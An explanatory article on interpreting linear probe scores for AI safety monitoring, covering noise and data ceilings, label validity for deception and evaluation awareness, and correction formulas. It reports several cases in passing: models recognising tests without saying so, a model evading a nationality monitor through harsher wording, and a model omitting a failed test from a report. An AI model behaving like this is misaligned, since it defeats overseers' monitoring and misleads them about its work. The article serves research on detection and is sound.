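# Linear probe scores in AI safety: estimating their ceilings and correcting for noise and limited data

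## What a linear probe score measures and what limits it

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression trained on a neural network's internal numbers to predict a label. The network might be a language model reading a conversation, and the label might be "this conversation is a test". If the probe predicts the label well on conversations outside its training set, the internal numbers contain that information in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. Researchers first used probes to find what a network represents and at which layer, a use that *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces to Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio in 2016. Probes now also serve as safety monitors, because they add very little computation to running a model.

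People use a probe's score as evidence about the model. A very high score is fairly easy to interpret, but a middling or low score is much harder, because it could mean that the model doesn't represent the concept, that the labels are bad, or that there is too little data.

### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, each list has 4,096 numbers.

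Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, followed a standard recipe. They took multi-step arithmetic problems and made two versions of each conversation, one clean and one with an earlier answer silently replaced by a wrong one. The label was 1 for corrupted and 0 for clean. They ran each version through a model whose weights stayed fixed, and recorded the activations at every layer, either at the last token or averaged over all tokens. Then, for each layer, they fitted a logistic regression:

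p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, each rescaled to a common spread, w holds one weight per activation, b is a constant, and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Training sets w and b so that p is high for corrupted conversations and low for clean ones.

To test the probe, they split the data into five parts, trained on four, scored the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been scored. They chose the layer with the best average score. They also ran a stricter version that held out whole problems, so that near-copies of a conversation could not appear in both the training and test data.

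Held-out testing matters more for linear probes than in most of statistics. Unless a penalty keeps its weights small, a probe with 4,096 weights can perfectly separate almost any 4,000 training points, even if the labels are random. Its training score is therefore almost no evidence of how well it will classify new data.

Some probes need no fitting. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts, where one prompt in each pair announced a real user and the other announced an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in activations across the pairs to get a direction. A new prompt's score is how far its activations lie along that direction.

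### Accuracy, correlation and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of items that the probe labels correctly. It means little without the chance level, which is 50% for two equally common classes and 20% for five. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) puts both cases on one scale by dividing the accuracy above chance by the maximum possible accuracy above chance. An accuracy of 60% becomes 0.5 with five classes and 0.2 with two. Accuracy also depends on the cut-off and on how common each class is. If nine transcripts in ten are ordinary use, a probe that labels every transcript "not a test" scores 90%.

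For graded labels, the usual score is the correlation between the probe's prediction and the label, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, before a model wrote anything, how often it would solve a given mathematics problem. They reported rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.64 for these success rates, depending on the model, and used AUROC for the yes-or-no question of whether the model would succeed.

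AUROC (many papers write AUC) is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. A value of 1.0 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value well below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank negatives above positives. Safety work relies on AUROC because it needs no cut-off and does not depend on how common the positives are.

Each of these scores applies only to a particular label. Goel and colleagues' probes detected corrupted conversations with an AUROC above 0.98 on all five model variants tested, but they were near chance at predicting whether the corruption would lead the model to a wrong final answer.

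### Why researchers want to say "has" or "lacks"

A safety test is informative only if the model would behave the same way outside it. Developers therefore want to know whether a model recognizes tests, and they usually have a second model search its written reasoning for remarks like "this looks like an evaluation". Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that this is no longer enough, because a drop in such remarks could mean either that a model recognizes fewer tests or that it recognizes them without mentioning it. When the UK AI Security Institute compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude, Opus 4.6 mentioned being under evaluation in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. When asked after the interaction, however, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic's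 researchers, using a method that translates activations into text, reported in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread that they had found cases where Opus 4.6 recognized a test without mentioning it.

Probes are attractive here because they don't rely on what the model writes. Researchers could mostly trust a model's good behavior in tests if they could show that it has no representation of being tested. If they showed that it has one, they would discount that behavior or set up a monitor.

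Here, saying that a model "has" a concept means only that a linear readout can recover the concept from the model's activations. As *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out, this does not show that the model relies on the concept when it acts. Testing that requires intervening on the activations.

### An invented example

This example and its numbers are invented. An auditor trains a linear probe for "this conversation is a test" on one model's 4,096-dimensional activations. The training set has 4,000 transcripts, and the test set has 1,000 others, 500 positive and 500 negative. A second language model, the judge model, was instructed to label the transcripts, and people have spot-checked some of the labels. The probe's AUROC is 0.74.

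The probe scores the positive example higher in 185,000 of the test set's 250,000 positive-negative pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.74. If its scores were unrelated to the labels, AUROC on a test set of this size would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.018. The probe's AUROC is therefore clearly above chance, but well below 1.0.

That number is also realistic. Heidari and colleagues scored above 0.7 at the best layer of each of six open models when separating ordinary user prompts from benchmark questions. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to emit a special symbol whenever it recognized a test, and used the symbol as the label. The best of ten linear probes reached a median of 0.661 across four datasets.

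### Four reasons for a low score

Wrong or disputed test labels are the most mundane reason. A flawless probe loses points every time the answer key is wrong. The success-rate study is a case where this may matter. Lugoloobi and colleagues estimated each rate from 50 attempts for the smaller models but only five for the larger GPT-OSS-20B, and for that model the correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.40 as they let it reason for longer. They read the fall as a signal that became harder to recover. That could be right, but a rate from five attempts is a rough measurement, and it gets relatively rougher if the true rates bunch together near 1 as the model improves. For deception, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks examples that anyone can label with confidence. (A label can also be perfectly repeatable and stand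 for the wrong thing, which is a separate problem.)

Too few training examples also lower a probe's score. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on between 32 and a million labels. With few labels, the probes scored near chance at telling true statements from false ones on every model in the main series. The models' weights never changed, so higher scores with more labels don't mean that the models learned the concept. Errors in the *training* labels also lower the score because they make the direction the probe learns less accurate, and more data can partly make up for them.

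*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports that with one to ten positive examples, adding many negative ones improved AUROC by about 0.05 on a spam dataset and an honesty dataset. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) reviews studies in which adding more of the same kind of data eventually stopped helping, while adding new kinds continued to help.

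The model may also represent the concept in a form that a linear probe cannot read, at least at the chosen layer and token position. Goel and colleagues could detect the corruption almost perfectly in later layers, but at the last token in the input layer they scored exactly 0.500. When GPT-OSS-20B reasoned at length, the linear probe of Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted success with an AUROC of 0.64, and a small neural network reading the same activations reached 0.76. Switching to a neural network doesn't reliably help, however, because on the success-rate version of the task it did far worse than the linear probe, 0.11 against 0.40. A single concept may also cover several distinct things. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) improved deception detection by 0.032 AUROC with a single universal probe and by 0.108 with probes matched to types of deception,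 although they chose the matches after the fact.

The failure of a stronger decoder also proves little. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes ten cases in which adding a vector to the activations made a model perform a task, but the answer could not be read from the activations using the model's own output vocabulary. A small neural network recovered the answer in five of the ten. In the other five, no method the researchers tried could recover it, even though steering worked.

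Finally, the model may lack the concept. The other three reasons do not support that conclusion, and the score alone cannot distinguish them from this one. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), the consensus on probing is that a negative result is weak evidence of absence and shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the point where someone looked.

The reasons for a low probe score are hard to tell apart in practice. In *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026), a probe for "is this a question?" reached 74.0% accuracy. The paper attributes this to genuine ambiguity, which suggests a problem with the labels. But it also explains that questions depend on subtle patterns in individual tokens, while the probe read an average over all tokens, which suggests that the information was in a form the probe couldn't read. Labelling the same examples repeatedly would help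 to show which problem it was. It can be just as hard to tell whether a probe has too little data or the information is in a form it can't read. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) compared linear probes with small neural networks on two datasets. The networks were usually slightly worse on the dataset with 565 examples, but on the one with 15,384 they were better in all twelve comparisons, by up to 0.032 on the F1 score, an accuracy-like measure. A researcher who had only a small dataset could easily conclude that there was no nonlinear structure to find.

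### Two ceilings and a floor

The noise ceiling is the score that a perfect predictor would get against the noisy labels or measurements in use. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, ran an experiment in which it is possible to work the ceiling out by hand. In their test sentences, 30% contained a demographic word such as "man" or "woman" and carried the matching label. The other 70% contained no such word and got a label at random. Now draw one positive and one negative. With probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 neither has a demographic word, and the best predictor in the world can only guess. In the remaining 0.51 of cases a perfect predictor gets the order right. The ceiling is therefore

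0.51 + 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.755

The actual probes scored between 0.67 and 0.73. On sentences that all contained a demographic word, probes on the same six models scored 1.000. An auditor who saw only a score of about 0.70 might report that the model was moderately biased, even though most of the 0.30 shortfall from a perfect score came from the labels.

Hai and Li attribute the remaining gap, between the actual scores and 0.755, to training on only 300 sentences. This is a different limit, the data ceiling, which is the score that a given kind of probe can be expected to reach with a given number of training examples. Wu and Wei fitted a curve for it. (They plot error, 1 − AUROC, so what they call a floor is a ceiling on the AUROC scale.) In their formula, a probe with D training labels covers a fraction D / (D + D₀) of the distance from 0.5 to the best score it would reach with unlimited labels.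 For a probe that reads all layers of a model with half a billion parameters, D₀ is 8,200 and the best score is about 0.82, so 8,200 labels give an AUROC of about 0.66. For a model with 72 billion parameters, D₀ is only 240. The 4,000 transcripts in the invented example could therefore be plenty or far too few, depending on the model.

The floor is the score a probe can reach when the network has not learned the concept, and it is often well above chance. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) reports results for probes on an untrained network. Their median accuracy was 0.653, or 0.802 with a different set of activations, because even random weights preserve much of the input text. Probes with shuffled labels scored 0.50, so chance would have been too low a baseline. Once the network was trained, the median was about 0.998.

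Sometimes a simple feature of the text sets the floor that a probe has to beat. For one small model, Lugoloobi and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.68 from a linear probe for success and 0.73 from question length. Picking the best layer also raises the floor. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes with shuffled labels averaged 0.488 across all layers but scored as high as 0.622 at the best one.

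### Which way a correction moves the conclusion

Adjusting for either ceiling raises the score, which makes it easier to claim that a model has the concept and harder to claim that it lacks it. Suppose the auditor finds that a perfect predictor could reach only 0.85 against the judge model's labels. The observed 0.74 then covers about two-thirds of the distance from chance to the ceiling, compared with just under half if the ceiling were 1.0. Anyone hoping to report a discovery therefore has a motive to assume very noisy labels, while anyone hoping to clear a model has a motive to leave the score unadjusted. A high floor weakens the claim that the model has the concept, because it leaves less of the score for the concept to explain. It does not establish that the model lacks the concept, which can be present without adding any information beyond what is already in the surface text.

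The floor needs the same correction as the score if both were measured against the same labels. Suppose a classifier reading only the words of the transcripts gets 0.72 in the invented example. Stretching the scale so that 0.85 becomes 1.0 raises the probe from 0.74 to 0.84, which looks like a much stronger case for "has", but it also raises the word classifier to 0.81.

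## Deciding what the labels stand for and which score to correct

Raising the auditor's 0.74 to 0.84 makes sense only if the judge model's labels are a noisy record of the concept in the claim. Reliability is whether a label would recur if someone labelled the same item again, and validity is whether the label names that concept. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, defines validity as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the target phenomenon. Reliability is necessary for validity but not enough, because a test can give the same score every time and still miss much of its target (*EvalSafetyGap*, 2026).

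People usually estimate noise ceilings from disagreement, for example between annotators or between repeated runs of a judge model. If the auditor estimated the ceiling of 0.85 this way, the corrected score of 0.84 estimates how well the probe would match whatever the judge model labels *consistently*. The corrected score partly measures how well the probe detects multiple-choice questions if the judge model tends to call any multiple-choice question a test. If repeated runs always gave the same labels, the ceiling would be 1.0 and the correction would not change the score, however wrong the labels were.

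This makes high agreement less reassuring. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, audited DeceptionBench, a set of scenarios for testing whether models deceive. Its reported agreement with human raters was 97.1%, but the audit found that 18% of the scenario prompts lacked the ground truth needed to judge an answer.

### What "deceptive" can mean

Researchers use "deceptive" to mean at least three things: someone told the model to deceive, the model said something false, or the model meant to mislead. These often occur together, but not in transcripts like the following.

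| Transcript | Told to deceive | Said something false | Meant to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to lie about a city, the model tells the truth | yes | no | no |
| Told to lie, the model explains that Ankara is in Turkey, then says it is in Luxembourg | yes | yes | no |
| The model gets a date wrong by mistake | no | yes | no |
| The model leaves a failed test out of a report so that nobody will notice | no | no | yes |

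The Ankara transcript is real and is quoted in the research group EleutherAI's 2026 retrospective on Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection competition. The benchmark Liars' Bench labels it deceptive because the benchmark defines a lie as a statement the model believes to be false, whether or not the model intends to mislead.

"Told to deceive" is the cheapest label, since the researcher writes the instruction. Natarajan and colleagues built their training pairs this way, with an honest and a dishonest system prompt for each scenario. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, worked out how often such labels match "said something false". In Jayabahu's game, a model knows a secret bit (0 or 1) and a rival asks for it. Each trial runs once under an honest instruction and once under a deceptive one. If d is the rate at which the model lies under each instruction, the two labels agree at the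 rate

½ [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

Gemma-2-9B obeyed both instructions every time, so the labels agreed completely. With complete agreement, the data cannot show whether a probe detects the instruction or the lying. When the deceptive instruction only asked Gemma to consider whether revealing the bit was wise, it lied in 3.8% of trials, and agreement fell to 0.519. Llama-3.1-8B lied in 11.8% of trials under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so its agreement was 0.785.

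The usual noise corrections don't suit Llama's 21.5% mismatch. They assume that labelling errors are unrelated to what the probe reads, but here the errors follow the instruction, which is what the probe learned to find. If a probe matches the instruction labels on 95% of these trials, it can match the lying labels on at most 83.5%, so correcting its score upward would move the score further from the probe's accuracy at detecting lies.

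Jayabahu also tested an extreme case by pasting in replies that stated no value, so none was a lie. The instruction labels were still perfectly repeatable, but they carried no information about lying. Probes distinguished the two instructions anyway, with an AUROC of 0.989 to 1.000, or 0.66 to 0.95 when tested on new episodes and new wordings.

Labelling statements as lies because they are false usually requires checking what the model believes, since otherwise honest mistakes would count as lies. *Telling FIBS* (2026) keeps a multiple-choice question only if the model gives the same answer in 10 out of 10 attempts, then adds a hint that pushes the model towards a different answer. Ten identical answers are good evidence that the model has a stable belief without the hint, but they don't show that it still holds that belief after seeing the hint, which it might have taken as evidence for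 the other answer.

One way to check a probe's validity is to test it on cases where one candidate meaning of the label applies and another doesn't. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls this kind of evidence discriminant, because it tests whether a measure tracks things that are conceptually unrelated to its target. Gupta and colleagues ran two published deception probes on honest transcripts in which the model was sarcastic, played a medieval peasant, or recited a deceptive line as an actor would, and the probes often flagged these transcripts as deceptive.

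### Why confident labels for deception are scarce

The label "meant to mislead" matters most for safety, but Smith and colleagues find a lack of examples that can be given it confidently. They focus on *strategic* deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to accomplish some outcome. Labelling a transcript this way requires knowing what the model believed and what it was trying to do.

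A behavior can mislead people without any plan behind it, the way a stick insect misleads predators. In one of the paper's cases, a model learned to summarize loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavored countries in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to conceal something, or it may have picked up a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues would guess it was a habit, but they think finding out would take further experiments. They generally recommend changing what the model has reason to believe and checking whether its behavior changes accordingly.

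Role-play causes a different problem. MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, includes a scenario in which the model is a secret service agent who hides a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions, describing its own upright posture, before assuring the president that all was well. The answer reads more like fiction than an attempt to deceive. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini models how plausible the MASK prompts were, the models rated most groups of prompts as much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked who would write such a prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher.

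An early version of the Harm Pressure dataset had a similar problem. In this dataset, the user says that a correct answer will help build a bioweapon and demands a single letter. A wrong answer is labeled deceptive if the model gets the question right without the threat. But Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then openly explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, so it was presumably not trying to deceive the user.

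Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to talk Gemini out of this. By contrast, "You can stop roleplaying now" almost always ended the roleplay with MASK characters, and it also worked when the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen". So when Gemini says it is Qwen after being told that it is, it may be reporting a belief that the prompt gave it, in which case labeling the statement a lie would be wrong.

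Even when all the facts are in the transcript, the labelling procedure can miss the deception. In one MASK scenario, a visitor asks whether church staff know about rodents. The model admits that they do, but invents reassuring details about where the rodents are. MASK checks only whether the staff know, so it labels the reply honest. A language model that read the whole transcript rated the reply deceptive, and across MASK its ratings often disagreed with the official labels. Such mislabelling matters a lot for scoring a probe one transcript at a time, but less for MASK's original purpose of comparing how honest different models are, because a similar bias may affect them all.

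### The workarounds

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems, and think that all of them are useful but none is enough.

Researchers could instead try to detect statements the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. These are easier to elicit than strategic deception, and a detector for them would catch any strategic deception that involves one. But training can hard-code a false statement, a character in a story can make one, and a prompt can change the belief that the statement supposedly contradicts. This approach therefore has slightly different versions of the same labelling problems.

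Researchers could take labels from the model's written reasoning. If a model writes that it intends to deceive someone, the label is fairly clear. But any deception the model doesn't write down gets labeled "honest", so a probe that detects only written plans to deceive would get a perfect score on this data. Yet researchers want probes largely to catch the deception that the written reasoning doesn't reveal.

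They initially thought it more promising to fine-tune a model to hold a known belief and lie about it. But fine-tuning directly shapes what a model does, and checking whether it also instilled the belief requires the same methods as checking what any other model believes. Training the model to hide the belief makes this check harder.

Studying agents at work would let researchers compare the agents' actions with their words, which is often how people catch liars. But real tasks also offer more innocent explanations for suspicious behavior, and current models may not deceive strategically in such settings at all. A probe trained on simple lies might generalize to strategic ones. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but they object that nobody can test it without the missing examples of strategic deception.

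They also suggest using games in which lying helps a player win, so that individual statements don't need labels. If giving one player a lie detector raises that player's win rate, the detector is probably useful. But without labels, this test can't be used to compute a ceiling on a probe's AUROC.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) have since tried to make the fine-tuning approach work in *Did you lie?*. They trained 13 models that state a hidden belief in their reasoning and deny it in their answers, and discarded transcripts whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. They also tested some of the models on new tasks. For example, one model trained to believe that its user is a woman used feminine forms when it translated the user's words into French. This is better evidence than most earlier work offers, but it is circular, as the paper acknowledges. Proving that a model believes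 the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so the dataset contains only lies that some method can catch. Selecting transcripts by their reasoning also gives an advantage to detectors that read the reasoning. A judge that read it reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82, while the other detectors reached 0.50 to 0.65.

For now, the safest course is to claim only what the labels stand for. A probe trained on instruction labels can support the claim that a model represents being told to deceive, and a ceiling correction can improve the estimate of how well the model represents it. Claiming that the model represents its own intention to mislead requires separate evidence.

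### Judges that know less than the model

A language model often assigns the labels, and it may be weaker than the model it judges. In Aletheia's Quest, detectors could use a judge with 9 billion parameters to assess models with 27 to 120 billion. EleutherAI found that this worked surprisingly well, but suspects it did so largely because most of the lies concerned facts the judge could check against its own knowledge.

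They tested this with 120 trivia questions, half of which Gemma 3 27B reliably answered correctly and half of which it reliably got wrong. They paired every question with the same reply, a denial of knowing the answer. The identical replies gave no clue, yet three judge models separated the false denials from the true ones with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether the small judge could answer the question itself was a better predictor, with an AUROC of about 0.82. A judge can apparently use its own ability to answer a question to guess whether the other model can answer it.

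That shortcut fails when the stronger model has information that the judge lacks. EleutherAI considers it unclear how a weaker judge could label lies that depend on weighing evidence or on a judgment call, and also expects omissions and distorted reporting in long tasks to be hard to label. The judge would tend to repeat its mistakes if run again, so a ceiling based on its repeatability would not reflect them.

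### One transcript, three ceilings

Annotators may still disagree even when the labels stand for the right thing. Suppose ten people read a transcript and seven call it deceptive. The best score a probe can get on it depends on what counts as the right answer.

If the answer key is the vote of one annotator picked at random, the best prediction is "deceptive", which is right 70% of the time, so the ceiling is 0.70. If the key is the majority vote, the same prediction is always right, and the ceiling is 1.00.

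If the key is the full distribution of votes, the probe has to report a probability p, and a common score is the cross-entropy, where lower is better:

−[0.7 ln p + 0.3 ln(1 − p)]

The best possible value is 0.611, at p = 0.7. A probe that reports 0.95 reaches the ceiling under both of the other rules, but here it gets 0.935, worse than the 0.693 it would get by always reporting 0.5.

The full distribution makes a difference only if the score uses the probability. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) rescored yes-or-no classifiers against soft labels. With the raw vote share as the soft label, a "yes" on this transcript would count as 0.7 of a true positive and 0.3 of a false positive, which is the average result of scoring it against one randomly chosen annotator. (The study pulls each share towards one half, turning 7 out of 10 into 0.67, because a few votes give only a rough estimate.)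 *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) shows that, with cross-entropy, training on randomly drawn votes has the same expected objective as training on the full distribution.

The choice should depend on why people disagree. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) stresses the difference between annotation errors and acceptable disagreement. If the three dissenters misread the transcript, the majority vote is the better label. If the transcript is a borderline case, a majority vote discards information and trains a model to be overconfident, as *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues.

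The score and the ceiling have to use the same rule, whichever one the auditor picks. Suppose a test set has equally common classes, annotators split seven to three on every transcript, and a probe matches the majority on 80% of them. Dividing 0.80 by the random-annotator ceiling of 0.70 gives an impossible 114%. The probe's expected accuracy against random annotators is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, which is 60% of the way from chance (0.50) to that ceiling. Under the majority rule, its accuracy of 0.80 is also 60% of the way from chance to the ceiling, which is now 1.00.

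The type of score determines which correction applies. The table covers only corrections for noise in the test labels. Measuring the effect of too little training data requires retraining the probe on training sets of several sizes, whichever score is used.

| Score | Correction for noisy labels | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Spearman's correction for attenuation: divide by the square root of the labels' reliability | At least two independent labels or measurements per test item |
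| Accuracy | Divide the distance above chance by the distance a perfect predictor would reach under the same scoring rule | Several independent votes per test item, or a trusted recheck of a random sample |
| AUROC | Divide the distance above 0.5 by the distance a perfect predictor would reach, given the contamination rates: a, the share of items labelled positive that are truly negative, and b, the share labelled negative that are truly positive | A trusted recheck of random samples from both the items labelled positive and those labelled negative, or several independent votes per item |

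## Estimating a noise ceiling from repeated measurements

Neuroscientists developed most of the methods for finding the ceiling on a correlation. Brain recordings are very noisy, but an experimenter can usually show someone the same picture again and see how much of the response recurs. To compare a neural network with a brain, researchers usually fit a linear readout from the network's activations to the response at one recording site, such as a neuron, and correlate its predictions with the responses to new pictures. The same method with an annotator's ratings in place of the neuron's responses is a linear probe for a graded label.

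To use these methods, the auditor in the invented example would need graded labels. Suppose four people rate each test transcript from 0 to 10 on how much it looks like a test. The auditor averages the four ratings, and the probe's predictions have a correlation of 0.56 with the averages.

### The best possible correlation

Each averaged rating Y is a signal plus noise. The signal s is the average that the transcript would get if new ratings kept coming in forever, and the noise is whatever is left over. Let f be any prediction that depends only on the transcript, as a probe's does. A tutorial, *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient*, derives the highest correlation that any f could reach, starting from the definition:

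corr(f, Y) = cov(f, Y) / [sd(f) × sd(Y)]

For any given transcript the noise averages out to zero, so no function of the transcript can covary with it. Therefore cov(f, Y) = cov(f, s). A covariance is also never larger than the product of the two standard deviations, so cov(f, s) ≤ sd(f) × sd(s). After substituting this into the definition, sd(f) cancels:

corr(f, Y) ≤ sd(s) / sd(Y) = √[var(s) / var(Y)]

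A prediction reaches this limit if it equals the signal, possibly on a different scale. The ratio under the root is the reliability of the averaged ratings, so the noise ceiling is the square root of that reliability.

If a single rating has noise variance σ² and the raters' errors are independent, the average of n ratings has noise variance σ²/n. The ceiling is then

√[var(s) / (var(s) + σ²/n)]

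If the signal variance is 4 and the noise variance of one rating is 9, averaging four ratings gives a reliability of 4 / (4 + 2.25) = 0.64 and a ceiling of 0.80. With one rating the ceiling would be 0.55, and with forty it would be 0.97. The ceiling for "looks like a test" therefore depends on the particular set of labels and how the auditor averages them, not on the concept alone.

*Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* (Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues, 2019) calls this limit the *test-data* noise ceiling because it assumes unlimited training data. (Functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI, measures brain activity through changes in blood oxygen.) This noise ceiling leaves out the data ceiling, which researchers estimate with learning curves.

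### Estimating the ceiling from the repeats

The formula requires the variance of the signal, which can't be observed directly, but the split-half method can estimate the reliability from the repeated ratings. The auditor randomly divides the four ratings of each transcript into two pairs, averages each pair, and correlates the two averages across transcripts. The two halves contain the same signal but independent noise, so their correlation equals the reliability of an average of two ratings. In the example, this reliability is 4 / (4 + 9/2) = 0.47.

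The auditor wants the reliability of four ratings, not two. The Spearman-Brown formula, which dates from work on mental tests in 1910, makes the conversion. If a measurement has reliability r, averaging k times as many repeats gives it a reliability of

k r / [1 + (k − 1) r]

With k = 2, the formula raises 0.47 to 0.64, and the square root is again 0.80. The formula assumes that all ratings of a transcript have the same expected value and independent errors of the same size. It also helps in planning how many ratings to collect. In this example, a ceiling of 0.95 would take about 21 ratings per transcript.

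The estimate from a single split depends on how the data happen to be divided, so researchers average over many random splits. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, recommend averaging after the Spearman-Brown step but before taking the square root, to avoid adding bias. If the halves correlate negatively, there is no real square root. In that case, Lage-Castellanos and colleagues set the ceiling to zero, which implies that no model could beat chance on those data.

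The across-trial variance method, where a trial is one repeat, estimates the noise without splitting the data. The auditor computes the variance of the four ratings within each transcript and averages these variances over transcripts, which gives about 9. Averaging four ratings divides the noise variance by four, leaving 2.25. The averaged ratings have a variance of 6.25 across transcripts, so the signal variance is 6.25 − 2.25 = 4, and the ceiling is √(4 / 6.25) = 0.80.

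Maier and colleagues' checklist covers two mistakes researchers can make with this method. The first is calculating the variance within each transcript with the divisor n instead of n − 1, which underestimates the noise and makes the ceiling too high. The second is failing to subtract each repeat's overall mean first. When the repeats come from different annotators, this subtraction keeps a generally harsh rater from adding to the estimated noise. It is appropriate if everyone rates every transcript, because a harsh rater then lowers all the averages equally. If different people rate different transcripts, differences in harshness make the averages noisier, and subtracting them would hide some of the noise.

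An older alternative is to estimate the signal and noise variances, use them to simulate clean signals and noisy measurements, and correlate the two. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues derived a formula that gave the same ceiling without simulation. It also agreed closely with the split-half method when they estimated the noise from differences between scanning runs.

### The missing square root

The ceiling on a model's correlation is the square root of the split-half reliability, not the reliability itself. The reliability is a correlation between two noisy measurements, so noise lowers it twice. Noise lowers a perfect model's score only once, because that score compares a clean prediction with one noisy measurement.

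Van Bree, Styrnal and Hebart (2025) reviewed the literature in *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* and found that the most common interpretation was to use the reliability itself as the maximum correlation. This sets the ceiling too low, so models look closer to it than they are. In the example, the auditor would divide 0.56 by 0.64 and report that the probe had reached 87.5% of the ceiling, when the correct figure is 0.56 / 0.80 = 70%. The auditor would then probably blame the labels for almost all of the shortfall and stop looking for other causes.

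If the score is R², the share of variance that a prediction explains, the ceiling is the reliability itself, not its square root. Even with the right ceiling, it's easy to confuse correlation with explained variance. *TRIBE* (2025), which describes a model that predicts fMRI responses to films, estimated the ceiling for its correlations from films that each participant watched twice, and took the square root. The model's correlation was 0.54 of the ceiling on average, which the paper describes as capturing 54% of the explainable variance. Explained variance is proportional to the square of the correlation, so the figure should be roughly 29%. Likewise, if the auditor's probe reaches 70% of the highest possible correlation, it captures 49% of the explainable variance.

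*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) applies the square root correctly to human ratings of how authentic images look. It also measures how much a model's predictions change when retrained, and lowers the ceiling to account for this second source of noise. Dividing a score by such a ceiling is a form of Spearman's correction for attenuation.

### Scoring against one repeat at a time

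Averaging recordings makes sense when one person sees the same picture many times. It works less well across people, because brains differ in their anatomy and in where they process things, so averaging can cancel real signal. Researchers often fit a separate readout for each person and score it against that person's recording alone. In the example, the ceiling for predicting one annotator's ratings is √(4/13) = 0.55.

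The leave-one-out correlation estimates this ceiling by correlating one repeat with the average of all the others. It tends to be too low because the average still contains noise. The trial-to-mean correlation includes the repeat in the average, so the two share some noise, which usually makes the estimate too high. With four annotators, the two methods would give 0.42 and 0.69, respectively, compared with 0.54 and 0.57 with forty.

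Another method, introduced by Martin Schrimpf and colleagues in 2021, predicts one person's recording from everyone else's. They trained a linear model on the other people's recordings, repeated this with different numbers of people, and fitted a curve to estimate the score with infinitely many. The linear model can use more information than a plain average because it can learn which people and sites best predict the person left out. But it can also overfit badly, since a scan of hundreds of sites in fifteen other people gives it thousands of predictors. Overfitting is much less of a problem with annotators. If ten annotators each rate every transcript once, the model has only nine predictors, and a thousand transcripts are plenty to fit them.

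### Bounds on the performance of the true model

Representational similarity analysis avoids fitting a readout. Researchers measure how much a brain's responses to each pair of pictures differ, do the same for a model, and compare the two tables of differences. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) gives lower and upper bounds on the score that the true model would get.

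For the upper bound, they find the single table that best matches all the participants' tables. If the score is a correlation, the best table is the average of the participants' tables after each is standardized to the same mean and spread. No model that makes one prediction for everyone can do better on those data. This bound is usually higher than the true model's score because the best table also fits the participants' noise. For the lower bound, they find the best table for all but one participant, test it on the person left out, and repeat for everyone. The true model should do at least as well on average, since its table isn't estimated from a few participants' noisy data.

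A model that scores clearly below the lower bound is missing something detectable in the data. A model that reaches the bound may still be wrong, but finding out would take more data.

An ordinary probe is closer to this case than to a separate readout for each person, because it gives each transcript one score regardless of who rated it. The auditor could use the same bounds for the probe's average correlation with individual annotators, replacing the best table with the annotators' average rating, computed after standardizing each annotator's ratings.

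### When the estimates are wrong

Maier and colleagues worked out what each of these methods estimates under a common model. They write each repeat of a recording as

recording = constant + Σₖ wₖφₖ + noise

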